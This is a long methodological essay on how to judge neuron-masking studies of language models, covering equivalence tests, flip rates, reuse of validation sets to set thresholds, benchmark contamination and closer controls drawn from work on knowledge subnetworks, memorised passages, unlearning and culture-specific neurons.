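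With 5,463 questions, a 1-point loss is statistically significant but still passes, because the results show both that the loss is real and that it is smaller than the margin. *That's just like, your opinion, man*, a psychology paper that uses both kinds of test, treats such effects as too small to care about. Zhu, Mak and colleagues (2020), in *NLPStatTest*, make the related point that two language systems almost never perform exactly equally, so a large enough dataset will make even a tiny difference significant.

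Harmless masking can also fail the test by chance. With 1,221 questions and no true effect, the observed change would fall within the required half a point of zero only about 43% of the time. Singh's formula for planning a study gives 1,546 questions for an 80% chance of passing, which is correct if the researchers only want to rule out a loss. If they also want to rule out a gain, 1,546 questions give only about a 60% chance, and they need about 2,140 for an 80% chance.

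A two-sided test is safer for a masking study, because a test only for losses would not detect Qwen3-14B's 4.9-point gain on QNLI, which probably came from a shift in the model's tendency to answer yes. A one-sided test can be reasonable when only one direction matters, as it did in *Effects of tDCS on the attentional blink revisited*, a replication of a brain-stimulation study that used one.

The two approaches lead to very different conclusions about the culture-neuron study. Yamamoto and colleagues found no significant fall on QNLI in any of the six models. If we compare each masked model with its intact version, again assuming that about 10% of questions changed between right and wrong, only Gemma-3-27b-it, which lost 0.6 points, passes with a 2-point margin. The result for Gemma-3-12b-it, which lost 2.6 points, is unclear. Phi-4, Falcon3 and Llama fail, with losses of 3.3, 4.3 and 15.8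 points. Qwen3-14B falls outside the margin because its score rose.

These verdicts would be the same if 20% of questions had changed, although correcting for related questions could make some of them less certain. The measured losses also include any harm from masking neurons in general. In phi-4, masking random neurons lowered the average score by 2.2 points, so most of its loss may have little to do with which neurons were masked.

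The margin needs a justification. In studies of lower back pain, a difference of 9 mm on a 100 mm scale can serve as the smallest that matters, because patients start to report feeling slightly better at that point. Control benchmarks have no such threshold, but the loss on the target gives some guidance. A 2-point margin is strict if masking lowers the culture score by 25 points, but far too generous if the drop is 3 points. The margin should also be compared with how far the benchmark score is above the floor. For Gemma-3-12b-it, 2 points are about a sixth of that distance on MRPC but only a thirtieth on CommonsenseQA.

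Researchers should choose the margin before they see the results, because a small change in it can change the conclusion. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of language model designs on the logarithm of perplexity. Five pairs counted as equivalent with a margin of 0.02, and all ten did with a margin of 0.03.

### Flip rate

Even when accuracy is the same before and after masking, the model may be getting different questions right. The flip rate is the share of questions on which masking changes the model's answer, including changes from one wrong option to another.

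Here is an invented example with 1,000 multiple-choice questions. Masking either set of neurons leaves accuracy at exactly 80%.

| Effect of masking | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Right before and after | 790 | 710 |
| Right to wrong | 10 | 90 |
| Wrong to right | 10 | 90 |
| Wrong to a different wrong answer | 5 | 40 |
| Same wrong answer | 185 | 70 |
| **Accuracy after masking** | **80%** | **80%** |
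| **Flip rate** | **2.5%** | **22%** |

McNemar's statistic is zero for both sets because as many answers change from right to wrong as from wrong to right. An equivalence test with a 2-point margin would pass set A but not set B, whose many changed answers widen the interval to 2.2 points on each side. With a few thousand questions, set B would pass too, and only the flip rate would show that masking it affects more than a fifth of the answers.

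Zhao and colleagues found a case of this in Pangea-7B, a model that handles images and text. They masked the neurons that fired most often on one culture's questions, then tested the model on questions about other cultures. Accuracy rose by 0.9 points on average, but 23.8% of the answers changed, compared with 6.5% when they masked random neurons. When they instead masked neurons that fired much more often for one culture than for any other, accuracy on the other cultures fell by 0.7 points and 7.3% of answers changed, barely more than with random masking. The share of changed answers shows that the first method interfered with the other cultures far more than the second, though accuracy alone would suggest that both spared them.

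The idea of counting flips comes from research on compressed models. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, defined flips more narrowly, as changes between right and wrong only. They stored models' weights at lower precision and found that up to 13.6% of answers flipped while accuracy changed by no more than about 2%. Removing the last few layers of Llama-2-13B, which is closer to masking, also changed more and more answers while accuracy barely changed.

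Many wrong answers become right when a model is disturbed. Dutta and colleagues explain this by how close in probability the model's top choices are. On MMLU, the average gap in probability between Llama-2-70B's first and second choices was 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. A small disturbance therefore changes a larger share of the wrong answers, and some of them become right by luck.

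Singh found similar cancellation in 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The median share of questions whose answers changed between right and wrong was about five times the median change in accuracy. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of these they got different questions right.

A flipped answer may not indicate damage, because many of these answers were close calls to begin with. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026), image classifiers that kept their accuracy after conversion to a lower-precision format still changed 2.4% to 4.1% of their decisions. Two conversions that differed only in the sample of images used to calibrate them gave conflicting decisions about as often. Flip rates therefore need a baseline from masking random neurons, as accuracy does.

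A flip rate well above that baseline is still a warning. Dutta and colleagues found that compressed models with many flips gave noticeably worse answers in open-ended conversation, even though their multiple-choice accuracy had held up. In a masking study, such a flip rate would also count against selective need, because it would mean the chosen neurons influence the model's answers on the control more than random neurons do.

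Yamamoto and colleagues report accuracy for the controls, from which readers can't tell how many answers changed. Masking changed Gemma-3-12b-it's MRPC score by only 0.6 points, but it could have changed 1% of the model's answers or 20%. The researchers have released their code, so others could rerun the experiment, save each answer, and calculate the flip rate, McNemar's test and the equivalence interval.

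## Validation sets and the choice of how many neurons to mask

Yamamoto and colleagues scored their masked models on the validation sets of CommonsenseQA and QNLI because the test answers are unpublished. This is harmless in itself, but a score on either a validation set or a test set is less trustworthy when researchers have already used the same questions to make a choice, such as how many neurons to mask.

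### Hidden test answers

To get a test score on QNLI, a developer has to upload the system's answers to the GLUE website. As Wang and colleagues explain, the site accepts two submissions a day from each user, to stop people from improving their scores by trial and error.

This works for a developer with one finished system but is impractical for a masking study. Yamamoto and colleagues scored six models using four prompts. Each model had 12 versions: one intact, one with culture-general neurons masked, and ten with random sets of neurons masked. That makes 288 sets of QNLI answers, which would take 144 days to submit. The website also returns only an overall score for each task, but the researchers' bootstrap and McNemar's test both require a record of which questions each model got right.

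One MRPC score already suggested that the researchers used that benchmark's test set, whose answers are public, and the other MRPC scores support this. The main results contain 12 MRPC scores for intact models and models with culture-general neurons masked. All 12 could be averages over four prompts on the 1,725 test pairs, but only two could be averages over four prompts on the 408 validation pairs. If the scores had come from a larger set, such as the training data, about four of the 12 would be expected not to match any possible test-set average.

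### Validation scores as a guide to test scores

Card and colleagues compared validation and test results for the reading benchmark SQuAD 2.0. It is related to QNLI, which takes its questions from the original SQuAD. For every pair of systems on the leaderboard, they calculated the difference in accuracy and the share of questions on which both were right or both were wrong. Both measures correlated at 0.99 between the validation and test sets. Developers had presumably tuned many of these systems on the validation set, so ordinary tuning seems to have done little to distort the comparisons.

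A masking study also compares pairs of systems, the masked model and the intact one, so this is good evidence that a validation set can be used to estimate the difference on the test set. It doesn't guarantee that the estimate is accurate to the nearest point, because the correlation can be very high when the systems differ widely. If the differences between systems had a standard deviation of 10 points, a correlation of 0.99 would still allow the validation and test differences to be typically about 1.4 points apart.

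Card and colleagues add that the validation and test questions must come from the same distribution, and that nobody must have inflated the validation scores, for example by training on the validation answers. The first condition fails for WNLI, a small GLUE task about what a pronoun refers to. Wang and colleagues warn that some of its validation examples reuse a sentence from the training set with the opposite answer. A system that had memorised the training answers would get these examples wrong, so its validation score would predict its test score poorly.

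### Three uses for a set of questions

The effect on the verdict depends on what the researchers did with the questions before computing the final score.

| Earlier use of the questions | Effect on the final score | Example from the culture-neuron study |
|---|---|---|
| None | No selection bias | BLEnD's short-answer questions |
| Choosing how many neurons to mask | Usually a small bias in favour of the chosen setting | CommonsenseQA, QNLI and MRPC for Gemma-3-12b-it |
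| Finding the neurons | Possibly a large bias | BLEnD's questions on food, work life and sport, which the researchers left out of the final scores |

MRPC is in the second row even though its scores probably come from a test set. The researchers looked at Gemma-3-12b-it's MRPC results when they chose the thresholds, so those results are no more independent than the ones from the two validation sets.

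The third row carries the most risk because it has so many options. Suppose that none of the 1.13 million neurons in Gemma-3-12b-it were related to culture and their attribution scores were pure noise. The top 1% would still average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean on the questions used to choose them, but they would have no average advantage on new questions. A researcher who tested them only on the original questions could wrongly conclude that they held cultural knowledge.

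Neuroscientists call this error "double dipping", a term Kriegeskorte and colleagues used in a 2009 warning about brain-imaging research. Typically, a researcher picks the spots in the brain that responded most strongly to faces in a scan, then uses the same scan to report how strongly those spots respond to faces. The remedy is to measure the response in a separate scan.

The culture-neuron study avoided the error by using different BLEnD categories for finding the neurons and for testing them. This was safer than splitting the items at random, because BLEnD has several versions of each question with different wrong options. If the researchers had assigned versions to the two halves by coin toss, about 94% of the questions with five versions would have appeared in both. Neurons chosen for a question about snacks would then have been tested on nearly the same question.

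The same error can affect controls. If researchers discard every neuron that scores highly on certain control questions and then measure collateral damage on those same questions, they will probably find less damage than they would on new ones. Yamamoto and colleagues avoided this by filtering neurons on one half of CountryRC and testing on the other.

### How the researchers chose 1% and 0.2%

Yamamoto and colleagues chose their thresholds by trying a range of values on Gemma-3-12b-it. They ranked the neurons, masked a growing share from the top of the list and watched the scores on cultural and control benchmarks. They did this separately for the MLPs and attention modules.

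With MLP neurons masked, the cultural scores fell steeply until the masked share reached about 1%, then more slowly, at about the same rate as the CommonsenseQA and QNLI scores. The researchers concluded that the neurons beyond 1% were less specific to culture. With attention neurons masked, the curves became similar at about 0.2%. The researchers then used both percentages in the other five models.

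An appendix gives the scores for larger shares of MLP neurons, with the attention share fixed at 0.2%:

| MLP share | Neurons masked | BLEnD | CulturalBench | CommonsenseQA | QNLI | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 64.2 | 78.1 | 79.7 | 75.4 | 78.0 |
| 1% (chosen) | 8,087 | 37.9 | 62.0 | 75.1 | 72.8 | 78.7 |
| 2% | 15,426 | 36.4 | 57.5 | 72.0 | 68.7 | 78.9 |
| 3% | 22,770 | 35.3 | 55.5 | 69.2 | 65.2 | 78.6 |

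Increasing the share of masked neurons from 1% to 2% lowers the BLEnD score by 1.5 points, CommonsenseQA by 3.1 and QNLI by 4.1. Yamamoto and colleagues infer that the extra 7,339 neurons play no specific role in culture.

The CulturalBench result complicates this reading, because the score falls by 4.5 points, more than on either control. BLEnD may have fallen so little only because it was already close to the 25% expected from guessing. Of the above-chance score that remained at 1% masking, the extra neurons removed about 12% on BLEnD, 12% on CulturalBench, 6% on CommonsenseQA and 18% on QNLI. By this measure, masking the extra neurons still did about twice as much damage on the cultural benchmarks as on CommonsenseQA.

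They were still much less specific than the first 1%, which removed 67% of the above-chance score on BLEnD, 30% on CulturalBench and 8% on CommonsenseQA. The benefit of adding neurons diminishes, but no clear point separates culture neurons from other neurons. The QNLI figure is also hard to interpret, because the appendix has no random baseline for the larger sets and random sets of 8,087 neurons already gave QNLI scores with a standard deviation of 4.8 points.

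The attention threshold matters far less. Raising it from 0.2% to 0.6% added 1,565 neurons and changed no benchmark score by one point or more.

The appendix tables include no shares between zero and the chosen values. Results for those shares would help support the claim that culture-general neurons make up less than 1% of the total. Smaller sets may well be more specific. Masking the 1,347 neurons that the researchers found with both BLEnD and NormAd lowered the BLEnD score by 15 times as many points as the CommonsenseQA score, compared with about six times for the full set of 8,087.

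The researchers examined other settings less closely. They kept the cutoff for the CountryRC filter at 1% throughout. Because Llama collapsed without that filter, a slightly stricter or looser cutoff might have changed its results considerably. They ran a preliminary experiment to choose another cutoff, for the neurons tied to single countries, but report only the value they chose.

### How much selection can flatter a result

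A setting chosen for its high score tends to look better than it is, because luck usually accounts for some or all of its lead.

Suppose ten settings are equally good and each score has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, the standard error from the earlier CommonsenseQA example. The highest of ten such noise values averages 1.54 standard deviations above zero, so the winning setting looks, on average, 0.9 × 1.54 = 1.4 points better than it is. The bias would be 0.5 points with two settings and 2.3 points with 100.

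The real bias is smaller when every setting faces the same questions. If the sample happens to contain many hard questions, all ten scores fall together, and this has no influence on which setting wins. Only the noise that differs between settings matters. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of each score's noise and $\rho$ the correlation between the noise in any two scores. The bias from choosing the best of ten is then

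$$1.54\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

With $\sigma=0.9$ and $\rho=0.9$, the bias falls from 1.4 points to 0.4. Counting questions gives the same figure. If any two settings differ in correctness on 2% of the 1,221 questions, the standard error of the difference between them is 0.4 points. Dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ gives the noise specific to each setting, and multiplying by 1.54 again gives a bias of about 0.4 points.

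The settings in a threshold sweep are tested on the same questions and also share neurons. The 2% set contains the 1% set, so the two masked models should give many of the same answers. The bias for Gemma-3-12b-it is therefore probably a fraction of a point. That could matter for a test with a 2-point equivalence margin, but it is much smaller than a 26-point loss on BLEnD.

Selection can also favour a conclusion by picking a setting that really suits it. The sweep gives an idea of how much this matters. The next table shows the loss on each cultural benchmark minus the loss on CommonsenseQA. Both losses are measured relative to the intact model because the larger sets have no random baseline.

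| MLP share | BLEnD loss minus CommonsenseQA loss | CulturalBench loss minus CommonsenseQA loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21.7 | 11.5 |
| 2% | 20.1 | 12.9 |
| 3% | 18.4 | 12.0 |

The choice of 1% can't have created the main result, because masking harms cultural knowledge more than commonsense reasoning at all three thresholds. Choosing 1% adds at most about 3 points to the contrast for BLEnD, and it gives the smallest of the three contrasts for CulturalBench.

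The choice of how many neurons to mask matters much more for the claim that general language ability is "largely unaffected". Gemma-3-12b-it lost 4.6 points on CommonsenseQA with 1% of neurons masked and 10.6 with 3%. On QNLI it lost 2.6 points at 1% and 10.1 at 3%. The researchers stopped at 1% partly because of how the controls behaved, so this model's control losses are small partly because of the stopping rule.

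### What the other five models add

The researchers tuned the thresholds only on Gemma-3-12b-it, so the other five models offer a fairer test. If luck in the sweep explained the result for Gemma-3-12b-it, its contrast between BLEnD and CommonsenseQA should have been unusually high. But two of the other five models had a higher contrast, and only Llama's was much lower. This largely addresses the concern that selection bias explains why masking harmed performance on cultural questions more than on commonsense questions.

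The evidence that the controls stay intact is weaker. All four models from other developers lost more on CommonsenseQA, relative to random masking, than either Gemma model did. The thresholds may suit Gemma models better, or the method itself may work better on them.

Reusing the same percentages prevents the researchers from picking a flattering threshold for each model, but it may leave some models with a poor one. In Llama, 1% might include many general-purpose neurons that a smaller percentage would leave out. Llama's low contrast is therefore fair evidence of how the method performs with fixed settings, but weaker evidence that Llama has no culture-specific neurons. Testing a range of percentages on Llama could help determine whether it has such neurons, provided the researchers used separate questions for the final test.

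### Contamination

A language model may also have seen public validation questions and their answers during training, a problem called contamination. MRPC dates from 2005, and CommonsenseQA and QNLI from 2018, so all three were online for years before the models in the culture-neuron study existed. Anyone can download QNLI's validation answers from Hugging Face.

Contamination raises the intact model's score, but it could bias the results of a masking study in either direction. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 300 of 1,000 control questions and gets 70% of the other 700 right by understanding them. Its accuracy is then 79%.

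If a model has memorised the answers to 30% of the control questions, and masking lowers its accuracy on the rest from 70% to 60% without affecting the memorised answers, its overall accuracy falls from 79% to 72%. The control then shows a loss of 7 points when the real loss of ability is 10, so masking looks less damaging than it is.

If masking instead erases the memorised answers and leaves understanding intact, the model has to work out all 1,000 answers and gets 70% right. The control score then falls by 9 points even though general language ability hasn't changed. This could easily happen with neurons that help a model recall facts, because the model also has to recall memorised benchmark answers.

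On a benchmark like WNLI, where memorised training answers lead to mistakes, erasing them could even raise the score.

The intact models' scores put some limits on how much the models could have memorised of QNLI and MRPC. On both tasks, the researchers' prompts used the same digits for yes and no as the Hugging Face files, so a model that remembered a row could have repeated its label. Yet the intact Llama scored only 64.4% on QNLI. Even if it guessed whenever it didn't remember the answer, it could have remembered the answers to at most about 29% of the questions. The real share is probably much lower, since the model must have understood some of the questions.

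The same reasoning is of little use for Gemma-3-27b-it and phi-4, which scored around 90% on QNLI, or for CommonsenseQA, where all six models scored between 77% and 82%. Those scores could come from understanding, memory or both. CountryRC is the control least likely to have been memorized because the researchers wrote it for the study, though models trained after its release may have seen it.

Researchers can check for memorisation by rewording the questions and shuffling the options. If the intact model does much worse on the new versions, it had probably memorised some of the originals. If the drop in performance from masking also changes, contamination has affected the control. People should also answer both versions, to check that the rewording hasn't made the questions harder.

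The test sets with hidden answers allow another check. Their questions are public, and researchers don't need the correct answers to compute a flip rate, so they could compare flip rates on the test and validation questions of CommonsenseQA and QNLI. If masking changed 5% of answers on the validation questions and 12% on the test questions, memorised answers might be keeping the validation score high. A difference in difficulty could produce the same gap, so it would help to repeat the comparison on a model known not to have seen the validation answers.

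### A cleaner protocol

Researchers could remove most of these doubts with data that already exist. For a study like that of Yamamoto and colleagues, the procedure might look like this:

1. Divide BLEnD's six categories into three pairs. Use one pair to find the neurons, another to choose how many to mask, and the last for the final score.
2. Use the controls' training sets, which a masking study doesn't otherwise need, to choose the threshold. This leaves the validation sets untouched for the final score.
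3. Write down the rule for choosing the threshold before looking at any results.
4. Apply the rule to each model separately, with random sets of the same size at every threshold.
5. Run the final questions once, and publish the scores from the whole sweep alongside them.

The third step matters because reasonable rules can give different answers. In the sweep on Gemma-3-12b-it, a rule that maximised the contrast between BLEnD and CommonsenseQA would select 1% from the three reported shares. The same rule with CulturalBench in place of BLEnD would select 2%. A rule that allowed a loss of no more than 2 points on CommonsenseQA would rule out all three, so a smaller set would be needed. Someone judging by eye where two curves become parallel could arrive at any of these answers.

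Separate sweeps would not add much computation. Yamamoto and colleagues report that computing the attribution scores took up to four hours per model on one high-end graphics processor (two for the largest model). A new threshold doesn't require new scores, because the neurons' ranking stays the same. The researchers would only have to mask a different number of neurons and rerun the benchmarks on a few thousand training questions.

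The main drawback is that fewer questions remain for finding the neurons. Searching with two BLEnD categories instead of three would leave roughly 8,000 questions, down from 12,701 in the original search. When the researchers searched with 5,048 items from NormAd, they suspected that its narrow scope had let irrelevant neurons into the set. One solution is to rotate the categories through the three roles and repeat the experiment each time. This would use all the data and show whether the same neurons turn up in every run.

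Training questions are also at least as likely as validation questions to have appeared in a model's training data. If memorised answers kept the control scores high during the sweep, the rule would allow masking too many neurons. The final scores on the validation set would then show more damage than the sweep did, and the researchers should report that damage without readjusting the threshold.

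## Controls closer to the target than general language understanding

Suppose a model's "culture neurons" hold all kinds of facts about countries, including their capitals, rivers and wars. Masking them would lower the culture scores. QNLI and MRPC scores would hardly change, because the prompts contain the text needed for the answer, and neither would CommonsenseQA scores, because few of its questions are about countries. The neurons would pass the check without being specific to culture. Questions about the capitals and rivers of the same countries, in BLEnD's four-option format, would reveal this, because masking would lower those scores too.

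Researchers have tried controls closer to the target for small sets of facts, memorised passages, personal details and single cultures. These controls can reveal damage that a general language test misses.

### Losing other facts while ordinary text looks fine

Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, searched GPT-2 models, which date from 2019, for the weights behind sets of 11 to 40 facts, such as "A chart is a map". They did not rank weights by an attribution score. Instead they trained a mask, letting gradient descent decide which weights to set to zero. The loss had four terms:

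$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{suppress}}+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{facts}}+\lambda_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}+\lambda_4\mathcal{L}_{\text{size}}$$

- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{suppress}}$ is low when the masked model has no idea how a target fact ends and spreads its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{facts}}$ is low when the masked and intact models make the same predictions on other facts of the same form, such as "A casserole is a dish".
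- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ is low when they make the same predictions on ordinary text.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{size}}$ is low when the mask removes few weights.

The first three terms use KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The factors $\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_4$ weight the terms.

To check that the terms had their intended effects, Bayazit and colleagues trained masks with one term left out. The table gives the change in perplexity for the smallest GPT-2 model, averaged over three sets of target facts. The intact model had a perplexity of about 73 on the other facts and 38 on ordinary text.

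| Loss used to train the mask | Target facts | Other facts | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four terms | +378 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
| Without $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ | +260 | +9.0 | +25.9 |
| Without $\mathcal{L}_{\text{facts}}$ | +21,141 | +1,698 | +0.2 |

The mask in the last row wiped out the model's knowledge of other facts, yet perplexity on ordinary text rose by only 0.2. This mask would have looked the most specific of the three if ordinary text had been the only control.

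### Why the control facts must be new to the mask

Testing on control questions that weren't used in training matters even more here than when researchers only filter neurons, because gradient descent can adjust the mask, weight by weight, until it preserves the 9,751 control facts in the training data without preserving facts in general.

Bayazit and colleagues therefore measured the damage on separate text and on 50 control facts that they had kept out of training. They chose which stage of training to take the mask from partly by how little the mask damaged performance on the controls. They list only those 50 facts besides the 9,751 used in training, so if they also used the 50 to make this choice, the reported damage is probably slightly too low.

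They found a sign of mild overfitting to the controls. When they restored randomly chosen weights to the masked model, perplexity on both controls rose at first and only later returned to its original level. If the controls hadn't depended on the masked weights, restoring a few would have made no difference. The mask was apparently a combination of deletions that happened to suit the controls as a whole.

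### Masking weights and masking neurons

Bayazit and colleagues also trained masks over whole neurons, and these did more collateral damage. The next table covers seven sets of target facts from WordNet, a database of word meanings, again in the smallest GPT-2. The shares refer to the upper half of the network, the only part they masked.

| Masked units | Share | Target facts | Other facts | Ordinary text |
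|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen weights | 1.4% | +591 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Random weights | 1.4% | +24 | +14.6 | +2.2 |
| Chosen neurons | 4.7% | +716 | +22.2 | +4.1 |
| Random neurons | 4.7% | +24 | +8.3 | +8.3 |

Masking the chosen neurons did half as much damage as masking random ones on ordinary text, but nearly three times as much on the other facts. The chosen neurons therefore look specific when the control is ordinary text, but not when it is the other facts, which are closer to the target.

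Bayazit and colleagues, like Zou, Jiao and Hu, suspect that the cause is neurons with several unrelated roles. Masking a neuron removes all its weights, including those that other facts depend on, whereas masking individual weights can remove some and keep the rest.

Mask size may explain part of the difference, because the neuron masks removed over three times as large a share of the network. When Bayazit and colleagues combined three weight masks for the same facts, removing 3.1% of the weights, perplexity on the other facts rose by 45. So weight masking can also damage the controls, though it spared them when the mask was small and had been trained as a unit.

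In a further test, they trained a mask to remove the facts behind 363 CommonsenseQA test questions, then fine-tuned the masked model on that benchmark. When they trained only a small answer-selecting layer on top of the model, accuracy fell by 14.4 points on those 363 questions and by 6.8 on the whole test set, which includes them. They also trained masks for a random half of the 363 and used the other half as the control. Accuracy was 3.6 points lower on the targeted half. This control is very strict because the two halves share a format and a source and differ only in the facts they need, and the masks still showed some specificity.

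### Memorised passages

Chang and colleagues used one memorised passage as the target and the others as the control. They counted a passage as memorised if Pythia-6.9B, a 2023 model, could reproduce 48 tokens almost word for word when given the 32 tokens before them, which were the start of the passage. For each of the 500 test passages, they masked the top-ranked neurons in every layer except the lowest. They measured how many tokens the model still got right in that passage and in the 499 others, and how much perplexity changed on ordinary text.

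| Selection method | Neurons masked per layer | Target passage | Other passages | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 0.1% | −29.2 | −3.8 | 0.16 |
| Hard Concrete | 0.5% | −57.7 | −14.7 | 0.52 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.1% | −16.9 | −2.3 | 0.27 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5% | −32.3 | −4.9 | 0.37 |
| Activation size | 0.1% | −11.5 | −2.5 | 0.12 |
| Activation size | 0.5% | −26.8 | −8.1 | 0.45 |
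| Random | 0.5% | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.02 |

Hard Concrete, which erased the most, also trains a mask to find a small set of neurons that lets the model recite the target passage. Unlike the training loss of Bayazit and colleagues, its training loss has no term for protecting other knowledge, so it doesn't penalize selecting neurons that many passages need. Increasing the share of masked neurons from 0.1% to 0.5% doubled the loss on the target and nearly quadrupled the loss on the other passages.

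Chang and colleagues describe a trade-off in which Hard Concrete erases more of the target and integrated gradients does less damage to other passages. The difference shrinks when the methods are compared at a similar drop on the target. With 0.1% of neurons masked, Hard Concrete removed 29 points from the target and 3.8 from the other passages. With 0.5% masked, integrated gradients removed 32 points from the target and 4.9 from the other passages.

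Perplexity would have given a misleading ranking here too. At 0.1%, integrated gradients changed perplexity the most of the three methods but harmed the other passages the least.

The damage to other passages was also uneven. In GPT2-XL, where Chang and colleagues sorted the passages by type, masking the neurons for one postal address badly damaged other addresses. Poems, Shakespeare and the Bible interfered with one another too. An average can hide this unevenness: at 0.5%, the 99 other passages lost an average of 4.8 points under Hard Concrete, but the average would be the same if ten related passages had each lost nearly 48 points and the rest nothing. Studies with close controls should report the loss for each neighbour, or at least for each group of similar ones.

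The interference may occur because Hard Concrete failed to find the neurons specific to each address, or because the model may use the same neurons for all of them. If the neurons are shared, no method could erase one address by masking neurons without affecting the others. Chang and colleagues leave the question open, and add that whether related passages should count as controls depends on the purpose. Deleting one person's address requires the other addresses to survive, but looking for "address neurons" doesn't.

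The other passages also helped rule out a misleading location. When Chang and colleagues masked about 300 neurons of GPT2-XL in a single layer, instead of spreading them over 47 layers, they usually erased much less of the target. The exception was a layer near the bottom of the network, but masking there also greatly damaged the other passages, so those neurons probably do basic processing that every text needs. On the target score alone, that layer would have looked like the place where the passage was stored.

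### Planting knowledge in a known place

A masking test can show that a set of neurons matters, but not whether the search found the right ones, because nobody knows where the model stored the passage. Chang and colleagues built a second benchmark to get around this. They took 156 sentences defining things that became known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, which were absent from the models' training data. For each sentence, they picked a random 0.1% or 1% of the MLP value vectors and trained only those until the model had memorized the sentence. They then ran each search method on the model and counted how many of the neurons they had trained it found.

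With 0.1% of the neurons in Pythia-6.9B planted, Hard Concrete found 46% of the planted neurons when it selected the same number of neurons as were planted, so more than half of its selections were wrong. When it selected five times as many, it found 82%, but only about one in six selections was correct. Integrated gradients found 29% and 40% at these two selection sizes, and random selection would find 0.1% and 0.5%.

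Chang and colleagues report that their two benchmarks rank the methods consistently. This holds for the methods that train a mask, which did best on both, but not always for the lower-ranked methods. In this setting, ranking neurons by activation size found 34% and 60% of the planted neurons, more than integrated gradients found, but integrated gradients erased more of the target in the masking test.

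The planted location is uncertain too, because training may have changed some of the chosen vectors in ways that don't help the model recall the sentence. A method that skipped those vectors would unfairly score lower. Each model learned only one new sentence, so the benchmark also has no control.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to larger bodies of data and added neighbours as a control. They used OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and invented 1,200 people, each with details such as an email address, birth city, phone number and driver's licence. They split the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Training on text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group. They also mixed in ordinary text to preserve the model's general abilities, and training on this text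 could change all the weights.

Boglioni and colleagues used three groups as the target and three as the control. For each type of detail, they selected 100 people from the target groups and 100 from the control groups whose details the model had memorised. They tuned the methods on other people.

They used this set-up to test unlearning methods, which retrain or edit a model so that it no longer reveals certain information. To see whether a method had changed the right weights, they computed the probability that a random weight from the target groups showed more sign of change than a random weight from elsewhere. A value of 0.5 means the changes were unrelated to where the data were located.

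SimNPO, which retrains the model to make the target answers unlikely, was the best existing method at removing email addresses from the smaller model. It nearly matched OracleGrad, a reference method that was given the planted locations and could change only those weights. But SimNPO scored 0.515 for location, against OracleGrad's 0.915, which its design almost guarantees. SimNPO's low score shows that a method can remove the target and largely spare the control while changing weights almost regardless of where the knowledge was planted.

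The difference between SimNPO and OracleGrad showed up after Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the models on other people's details and then asked about each target person 200 times. More email addresses resurfaced after SimNPO than after OracleGrad, but the two methods were equally good at keeping the numerical details from resurfacing.

The control in *LACUNA* could have been closer to the target. The two always concern different types of detail, such as email addresses and phone numbers. Boglioni and colleagues chose different types because some methods did badly at unlearning in early trials where the target and control were the same type. AlphaEdit, for example, lowered performance on both almost equally when they were similar in structure. Removing one person's email address while keeping another's is the harder test, and it is also what a person asking for deletion would want.

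Planting knowledge avoids the circularity that Boglioni and colleagues see in using an attribution method as the answer key, where a search method would score well for agreeing with the attribution method even if both were wrong. But knowledge learned in ordinary training may be spread more widely than planted knowledge, and they acknowledge that memories in ordinary models may not be very localised.

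### One culture against the others

Zhao and colleagues tested how masking the neurons found for one culture affects answers to questions about others. They asked three models that handle images and text English questions about pictures of local food, clothing and landmarks. They sorted the questions into 25 cultures by country and language, used 5,178 to find the neurons and kept 5,196 for the test. For each culture, they masked 1% of the MLP neurons in the part of the model that generates text.

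The paper's own method, ConAct, selects neurons that fire much more often for one culture than for any other. The paper compares it with several other methods, including LAPE, which selects neurons whose firing is concentrated in few cultures. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | Method | Same culture | Other cultures | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
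| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | ConAct | −5.5 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Pangea-7B | ConAct | −4.3 | −0.7 | +1.0 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | ConAct | −1.4 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | LAPE | −4.4 | −4.4 | −0.5 |

In Qwen2.5-VL, masking ConAct's neurons damaged performance on their own culture over eight times as much as performance on the others. It changed 12.6% of answers about their own culture and 4.3% of answers about the others, where masking random neurons changed slightly more. This is good evidence of specificity, though the effect is modest. The evidence is stronger for the average across cultures than for any one culture, because some cultures have only about 100 test questions, so a 5-point loss is about five questions.

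Masking the neurons LAPE selected in LLaVA lowered the target culture's score by 4.4 points, far more than masking random neurons did, but it lowered every other culture's score just as much. Without the other cultures as a control, LAPE would have appeared to find neurons specific to the target culture. The equal damage may come partly from how LAPE selects neurons. It picks each culture's neurons from one shared pool of candidates, so the same neuron can be masked for many cultures, whereas ConAct assigns each neuron to only one culture.

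Yamamoto and colleagues ran a similar experiment in text-only models. Besides the neurons they consider common to all cultures, they looked for neurons specific to each of eight countries. For each country, they took the top 0.3% of neurons on its BLEnD questions, applied the same CountryRC filter, and dropped any neuron whose score for that country was less than half a standard deviation above its average over 16 cultures. This left 2,101 to 3,041 neurons per country in Gemma-3-12b-it but only 345 to 782 in Llama.

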